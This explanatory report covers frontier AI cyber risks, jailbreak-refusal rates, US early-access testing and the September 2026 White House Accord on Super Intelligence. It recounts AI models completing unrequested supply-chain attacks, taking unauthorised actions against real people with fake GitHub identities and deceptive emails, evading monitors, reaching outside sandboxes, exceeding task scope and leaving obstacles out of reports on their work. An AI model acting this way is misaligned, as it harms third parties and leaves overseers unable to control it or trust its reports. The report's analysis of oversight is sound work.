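The public and the testers use versions of the same model, so keeping Astra's full abilities from the public depends heavily on refusals and filters. OpenAI improved these safeguards considerably. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A persistent attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, eight attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the model's refusals, so the true odds should be much lower. The calculation still explains why OpenAI needs those other layers, and why one of its harder tests counts the model as failing if any one of many attempts succeeds.

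AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without some of those layers, in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

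This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results. After the Hugging Face incident, the company took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added surrounding security infrastructure as bait, to see whether a model would attack it instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Both sets of results can be right. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. A model that attempts an attack half as often as its predecessor but succeeds ten times as often will complete five times as many. The two tests also put the models in different situations, and good behaviour in one may not carry over to the other. OpenAI conceded a similar point on 9 September, when it revised Astra's system card to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

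The AISI result is more worrying for tiered access than a successful jailbreak would be, because vetting users would not have helped. Vetting would not have helped with Mythos 5's behaviour in the weakened sandbox either. The test doesn't show how often Astra would behave this way in a real deployment, where OpenAI runs other safeguards, but it suggests that OpenAI can't count on Astra to stay within its task when the cyber filters are off.

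One of those other safeguards, which OpenAI added for this release, is a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for a customer, and can stop the work. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it mostly saw this when Astra was instructed to do it. Still, these tests found the monitor weakest when the model tries to hide something, which is when monitoring matters most.

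### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI shelved the release in late September because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI also cited a problem with how the model told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

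Giving GPT-6.1 only to Daybreak members would not have fixed either fault. A security team might even have been a worse place for it than an office, because a model that exceeds its instructions there can use hacking tools. OpenAI also temporarily paused training of its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, but ChatGPT customers on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use them from the first day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). In an internal test on browser flaws disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2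 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, although no model solved the firm's 15 hardest challenges or broke into a fully protected target.

OpenAI responded by making the default limits stricter. It acknowledged that this hinders some legitimate vulnerability research and that the new public models, though more capable than GPT-6 Astra, are less useful even for permitted security work.

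PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had put on open sale capabilities comparable to those of its most capable cybersecurity model, which it had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. That is true of the underlying model but misleading about what a customer can get it to do, if OpenAI's account of the stricter limits is accurate. The difference depends on how strong the safeguards are, and these had weakened in one respect. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it adjusted the models' refusals after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI seems to have compensated by making the models refuse more requests, including some from defenders without special access.

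The new models also share one of the faults that OpenAI had cited for holding back GPT-6.1. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they had run into when reporting on their work. OpenAI says it is investigating. GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, which the public never got to try. But OpenAI explained holding GPT-6.1 back by saying only that the model wasn't as good as it wanted, so outsiders can't tell how much better the next one had to be.

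## The US government's voluntary early-access framework

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whether most of their 2026 models were ready for release, but federal officials intervened in launches by both companies in June. The US government has also been setting up more regular early access to models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has agreements with five developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a separate framework under which developers can show officials their most capable models before giving them to selected partners. On paper, neither arrangement lets the government stop a release.

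### The CAISI testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that CAISI belongs to. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

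According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI gets models before their public release and may continue testing them afterward. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, though NIST doesn't specify which ones. Testers who ask the public version of a model for attack code may learn only that it refuses. With the safeguards off, they can find out whether the model can write the code, and so what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak or a stolen copy.

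Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

Testing models with safeguards off carries its own risks. In July the UK's AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber classifiers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building better network controls.

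NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements, and mentions no power to block a release. If CAISI found that a model could take over a power company's network, it could warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer would still choose the launch date under the agreement.

Even without a veto, CAISI could put pressure on developers by publishing its findings. The 2024 agreements did not provide for publication, as the Congressional Research Service noted, but CAISI did publish some reports. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause the reports while they implemented the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. During the pause, a developer that ignored a CAISI warning would have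 had less public criticism to fear.

### The executive order of 2 June

In late April, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a review system. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the Times, reports that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models without the power to block them. The executive order Trump signed took that approach and limited the government's access to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

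*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to officials, who must develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models meet it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had weak cyber capabilities would presumably fall outside the framework.

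Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know what the threshold is. The framework therefore lets developers ask whether a model still under development would count as covered.

A developer with a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order, this period ends when the partners are due to get access, although news reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and a public launch, so a developer could give its partners two months to look for flaws, or only one day, which would leave them almost no time to patch anything.

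The order doesn't name the trusted partners. The developer and the government choose them together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A separate section doesn't make anyone a trusted partner, but it may indicate whom officials had in mind. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

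The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so an agency can't cite that section as grounds for vetoing a release. But the order preserves the authority that agencies already have under existing law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals.

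The order gives developers no enforceable rights either. If officials kept access to a model for 45 days, its developer could stop cooperating but could not sue under the order.

Participation has other drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps in protection because major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

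### The framework shown to companies in August

The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish the document, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

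Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) is the main source for the reported details below. The official ones come from the order itself.

| Detail | Status |
|---|---|
| Participation is voluntary | Official |
| The NSA director designates covered models with the help of a classified benchmark | Official |
| The government may have access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Official |
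| Only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks can be covered | Reported |
| Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review | Reported |
| Developers should submit models that are close to their public form | Reported |
| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Reported |
| Employees have limited access during the review | Reported |

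People briefed on the framework told Axios that it didn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't plan around it. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

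Asking for nearly finished models makes sense because capabilities can change late in development. But a developer that learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch has little time to fix it.

The limit on employees could matter most. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. Under that reading, it would address the risks of internal use, which a restricted rollout does not. It would also burden a company that relies on its newest model to write code. But Axios did not specify whose employees the limit covers. The order calls for protections against insider risk when the government gets access to a model, so the limit may apply to officials who handle the government's copy. It's hard to tell which reading is right without the document.

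The exclusion of open-weight models is clearer. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting an open model after release. Mitchell reported that officials told companies at the briefing they might include open models later. They had a practical reason not to restrict released models, because nobody can recall the copies. This also makes a review before release more useful for an open model than for a closed one.

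Nolan pointed out that the framework also excludes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open releases worry US officials most. Including open models might not change that, because a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer its unreleased model to the NSA. It would probably mainly affect American developers of open models, including Nvidia, whose staff attended the briefing. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

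Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and the UK did not respond. The UK has relied on voluntary access through AISI, but Kelly (2026) wrote in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI would reportedly not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

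### Whether the companies agreed to it

Accounts of the 4 August meeting differ on whether the companies agreed to take part. Nolan wrote that the attendees "agreed to the proposed arrangement". Forlini, also writing for Fortune, had written two days earlier that they "may choose to participate". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

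These accounts may be compatible. A company can tell officials that it supports a procedure without promising to submit its next model, and it can take part in discussions without signing anything. Nobody has published a signed agreement. Attending the White House briefings is therefore poor evidence that a company has joined. Companies that were absent did not necessarily refuse, because the briefings were by invitation and people familiar with the discussions expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework.

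### A model ready on 1 March

Heron, the invented model that can break into widely used software, shows how the framework might work. In this example, Heron is a closed model that is ready on 1 March, and its developer wants to participate. The table uses the full 30 days and includes assumed details where the order doesn't specify them.

| Date | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | The developer asks officials whether Heron, still in training, would be covered | The order allows this |
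| 1 March | The NSA director designates Heron, and officials get access to a nearly finished version | The order, plus press reports on the version |
| 2 to 9 March | Officials from several agencies test Heron in a secure environment that logs each user | Press reports |
| 10 March | The developer and officials settle on 20 trusted partners | The order, except for the date and number |
| 20 March | Officials report that Heron can break into a common hospital records system | Invented |
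| 21 to 30 March | The developer improves Heron's refusals, and officials test it again | Invented |
| 31 March | The partners get Heron, and the records company starts repairing its software | The order's maximum, with invented partners |
| 21 April | The developer releases Heron to the public | The developer's choice |

Under the 14-day limit that some companies wanted, the partners would have received Heron on 15 March, before officials found the hospital flaw. The 90-day period in the May draft would have lasted until 30 May. By then a rival might have released an equivalent model.

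Asking in February saves the developer time, because the order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision. If the developer waited to ask and the decision came on 11 March, a full 30-day review starting that day would last until 10 April, 40 days after Heron was ready.

Suppose that on 20 March officials ask the developer to delay Heron until summer, and it refuses. Nothing in the order extends the window or requires the model to pass a test. The developer could give Heron to its partners on 31 March as planned, or leave the framework and sell the model to the public the next morning. It would still have to consider whether officials could use export controls against Heron, as they did with Anthropic's models.

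### Secrecy and informal licensing

The dispute over secrecy involves both classified and unclassified material. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and officials treat the threshold as classified too. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework document, which contains the rules for the review, is not classified. The White House chose not to publish it.

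There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack American officials fear most. Neither argument applies to rules on who conducts the review or what happens when the two sides disagree. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

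Secrecy about the framework could reduce participation. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies that hadn't been briefed would stay out because they didn't know enough about it to opt in. Nolan reported that some smaller developers also feared losing customers to rivals with "government-approved" models.

The public can't check the companies or the officials. If Google released a model ten days after submitting it, outsiders could not tell whether the review had finished early or Google had ignored it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework. He argued that the agencies implementing the framework have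 no executive privilege and that a final decision of this kind is a public record.

The administration has only briefly defended keeping the framework secret. The White House official told Axios that when materials are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Mitchell reported two further arguments for secrecy, national security and that the framework was still changing. The second is weak, because agencies can publish a document and revise it later. Semafor reported that officials told companies at the briefing they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

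Critics also disagree about whether the framework is too strict or too lenient with developers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) more cautiously described the order as voluntary in form, but noted that it sets up classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. McGuire objected partly because the rules are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing instead.

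Thierer's description is wrong if it refers to the order's text, which denies any licensing power. The administration can fairly cite that clause and developers' right to decline to take part. His argument is stronger as a prediction about how companies will behave. A developer may feel obliged to seek approval if it expects trouble for releasing a model without it, and the export controls gave every developer a reason to expect trouble. Less than a week after the controls took effect, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A published framework could have eased that concern by explaining which findings would lead officials to intervene.

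Some critics want to move the work elsewhere. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian agency. She argued that people should be able to see and question the process, which is difficult when the NSA director makes the key decision.

### What has happened since August

The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has done so since. There is also no public confirmation that officials have extended it to open models.

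Before the framework was complete, officials reviewed several models during the summer, including GPT-5.6, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. No developer or agency appears to have publicly named a model that went through the finished process, but a review could have happened without an announcement because much of the process is secret.

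CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling models that escape their operators' control, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One practice is to start or resume a deployment only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, which leaves the decision with the developer.

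CAISSI may be poorly placed to take on more work. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a second-hand summary to be read with some caution, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its regular assessments and had no permanent director. It puts annual funding at $10 million. If that is right, the office with the most experience of testing unreleased models lacks permanent leadership just as the government takes on more of this testing.

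Oversight may soon change again. On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how to oversee the technology, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its deadline is therefore 1 February 2027. The force is considering mandatory incident reporting, which would go further than anything in the June order. Members of the force met six developers on 3 December, but Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) covers the White House Accord and doesn't mention the early-access framework.

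## The White House Accord of September 2026

The December meeting was about a pledge that President Trump and the leaders of six companies had signed at the White House on 29 September. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The companies promised to monitor their models and have others check the monitoring, but did not promise to limit who can use the models.

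### What the companies agreed to do

The text fills a single page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* both quote most of it. It makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to do four things:

- "implement" robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, around areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
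- "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- "partner with" an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended
- "designate" an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find

Because the controls apply during training, they also cover internal use, unlike a restricted rollout.

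The controls are also supposed to "ensure" that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine linked this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached beyond their test environments. No developer seems able to guarantee this yet, and even Mythos 5.2 sometimes reached outside its sandbox in Anthropic's tests. But the companies promised only controls meant to prevent break-ins, so a signatory whose model broke into a hospital's network could argue that it had kept its word by having controls in place.

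The auditor's job is only to check whether a company's controls work as the company intends. Suppose a developer saves computing power by having its monitor inspect only one session in a hundred for break-in attempts. If the monitor catches every attempt in those sessions, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even though about 99 percent of attempts would go unnoticed. A good auditor would criticise that design, but the Accord doesn't require auditors to do so.

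The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document neither names the auditors nor sets technical standards for what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes the lack of a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may settle some of these matters themselves.

The audit results go to the board committee. The Accord doesn't require a company to publish them or show them to the government. In this respect it is less demanding than the White House commitments of 2023, which included public reporting.

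### How much the wording binds

Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that the document carries no legal weight and suggests that companies "should" adopt the four layers of controls. The text also describes the companies as "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, so the Accord is more than a recommendation, and a signatory that never hired an auditor would have broken a promise.

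Breaches of the other promises would be harder to prove because the Accord doesn't define "frontier model", "robust control" or "independent committee". Two companies could disagree about whether a director with a large shareholding is independent, and both could claim to comply.

The National Law Review found that the Accord has no penalties, no certification process and no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, which is a poor comparison because courts can enforce a constitution.

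A broken promise could still have legal consequences. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, counts possible action by the Federal Trade Commission in the Accord's favour. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It would have a fairly simple case against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but a difficult one over whether a company's controls were "robust".

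### No limits on who can use a model

The Accord requires companies to monitor their models during deployment, but it contains no rule about who may use a model or when. It doesn't mention approved users, a waiting period or government testing before release, so a company that signs it has not promised a restricted rollout.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, has signed the Accord. Its controls detect Heron's hacking skills, its internal team and its auditor confirm that the monitoring works, and its board committee reads their reports. The developer could then immediately sell Heron to everyone without clearly breaking the Accord. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further, because they could rule out a release altogether.

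The controls could still lead to a restricted rollout. If the board committee treated Heron's hacking skills as a problem the company had to fix, the company could filter the public version, limit the model to forty organisations or postpone the launch. The Accord leaves that choice to the company. It also doesn't settle whether a dangerous capability counts as a problem when every control is working.

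The Accord's controls are better suited to catching misbehaviour by the model itself. The monitoring should reveal faults like GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to go beyond the tasks it was given, although OpenAI had shelved that model before the signing.

A developer can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, so it can't keep the promise about deployment in the same way. The Accord makes no separate provision for open-weight models, but Nvidia, which develops open models, signed it anyway.

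### The December deadlines

The signatories set no dates in September, and the Accord made nobody outside the companies responsible for following up. On the day of the signing, Trump was planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He set up the Super Intelligence Force the following week, and it adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

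Members of the force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December and agreed on a timetable. CNA quoted the White House's statement, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | What each company is to do | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting technical controls in place | Agreed |
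| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim to" |

The wording is weakest for the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes what the auditor finds. A company whose committee first met in March would have missed an aim but arguably kept its promise. The December deadline for controls is also modest, since a company can meet it by announcing how it will introduce them.

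It isn't clear whether the "minimum internal standards" will be the same for all six companies. The word "internal" suggests that each may write its own. If so, the companies will have the same structure of teams, auditors and committees, but one company's minimum could be much lower than another's.

The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because each company must hire an auditor up to a month before it has standards for the auditor to check against. The auditor could use that month to help write the standards, which would probably improve them, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to make.

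Even so, the dates improve the Accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which Semafor still called nonbinding. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The deadlines could also help the Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due by 1 February. By then it should know which companies have hired auditors, although it will have had almost no time to judge their standards.

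The White House mentioned no consequence for missing a deadline, and the timetable contains nothing about restricting access to models.

### Whether the Accord improves on existing practice

The best argument for the Accord is that all six companies made the same promise. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) noted that their leaders disagree about how large the risks are. A company that worries less has less reason to pay for outside checks on its own, so a common baseline matters most for such companies. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and said the whole industry could adopt it. Others at the gathering, including representatives of Microsoft, did not sign.

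The Center for AI Safety wrote in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than existing ones, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently promised to admit embedded evaluators.

That objection is strong for those two companies, since an auditor who only checks whether controls work as intended may see less than an embedded evaluator would. It is weaker for the others. CAISI tests models from Google and xAI, for example, but those tests measure what a model can do, not whether the company's monitoring works. The Accord may therefore have changed little at the companies that had promised the most, but somewhat more at the rest.

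The National Law Review defends auditing more generally. Banks and public companies already rely on independent testing, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. AI developers also know things about their systems that regulators don't, and detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Londono likewise regards the Accord's flexibility as an advantage. But audits in those industries are usually backed by law, and a bank that fails one answers to a regulator, while an AI company that fails an audit under the Accord answers only to its own board.

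Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. His change would leave the rest of the Accord intact and make it much harder for a company to hide a bad result. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*.

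David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing law already punishes companies that neglect security. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful in advance, but less so when the possible damage is more than the company could pay for. Several of the dangers in the Accord, such as chemical attacks, could cause that much damage.

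### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Supporters can point to the Accord's acknowledgement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The signatures of six companies could make such a law easier to pass, because those companies would find it awkward to oppose a requirement they have called critical to a safe future.

Trump's signature may matter as much as theirs. Eastland reported that Trump had earlier dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as "a hoax". His officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to evaluate frontier models, partly because of the groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Now that Trump has endorsed outside auditors in writing, he will find it harder to reject them in a bill.

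Politicians could also use the Accord as a reason not to legislate. Eastland described it as an attempt to sidestep new government rules at a time of widespread concern about AI. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a Quinnipiac University poll had found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, attended the meeting and has called for voluntary commitments, while other members of Congress propose mandatory ones. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting showed that the government was listening to people's concerns but still believed regulation inhibits innovation.

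The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. California passed a law on audit standards in September independently of the Accord. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations should better indicate whether the administration sees the Accord as a first draft of a federal law or as a replacement for one.

In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), published a week after his first article, Londono of the Cato Institute argued that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression. A company that remembers the export controls on Anthropic's models may treat a White House request as an order, even when it concerns a nonbinding pledge. That would make the Accord more effective than its text suggests, but it would also let officials demand things the companies never agreed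 to.

### What the regular meetings could allow

The Center for AI Safety suggested that the promise to meet regularly could be the most important part of the Accord. Amodei has said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for safety discussions. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. If the Accord served as the waiver Amodei wanted, companies could discuss safety with less fear of such claims.

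They might even discuss restricted rollouts, since "best practices" is broad enough to cover an agreement to give defenders a model with Heron's abilities a month before the public gets it.

The Accord probably gives companies little protection from antitrust suits. A president can't exempt companies from antitrust law by signing a pledge with them. Federal enforcers might choose not to sue over meetings that the White House had encouraged, but private plaintiffs still could. Sharing techniques for detecting break-ins is much easier to defend in court than agreeing to keep a product from paying customers. A company's lawyers would probably want a clearer assurance than the Accord before they approved an agreement to withhold a product.

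## The joint restrictions on cryptography findings in December 2026

On 5 December, two days after the Accord meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they were withholding research rather than a product. Each company had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and neither would publish its methods. Readers could easily confuse this announcement with one that eight technology companies made on 2 December, which restricted nothing.

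### What the companies found

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It also lets a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. Two of the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that would take an ordinary computer impractically long to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has published post-quantum standards, which rely on different problems.

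Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed long before the models did. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

They also did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave the best public clue when he wrote that "we were briefed on something". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needed attention, according to The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026). This cautious advice is not evidence that anyone has broken either method. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's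 firm found no sign of a practical break in what the government had disclosed, but it could analyse only the public material.

The two companies said that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reason to clarify this because on 30 November Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of those standards. One paper describes a new attack for quantum computers. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe and would be far slower than existing attacks. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported a US official's statement that the government's warning, two days after the papers were published, concerned a different discovery.

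### The statements of 2 December

That warning came from the NSA, which announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Arab News quotes the agency as calling this, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat". But in a second notice the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters reported in *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) that it could not reconcile the two statements.

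They are compatible if the main danger is to secrets that must be kept for years. The NSA noted that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a spy agency records a diplomatic message in 2026 and learns to read it in 2032. If the message had to stay secret until 2040, the threat was already significant in 2026, even though nobody could break the encryption then. A credit card number recorded at the same time would probably have expired by 2032. The government hasn't said whether this is what it meant.

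Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance. In a two-sentence statement, which OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* gives in full, the companies supported moving to NIST's new standards as soon as possible and said they were helping others do so, but they made no promise about AI models.

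Meta and xAI are not among the eight signatories, but their absence is not evidence of how either company releases its models. The statement does not prevent a signatory from offering its strongest model to everyone, and a company can restrict access to its own model without signing. Some signatories, such as Cloudflare and Oracle, aren't known for developing frontier models but run a lot of the infrastructure that has to change.

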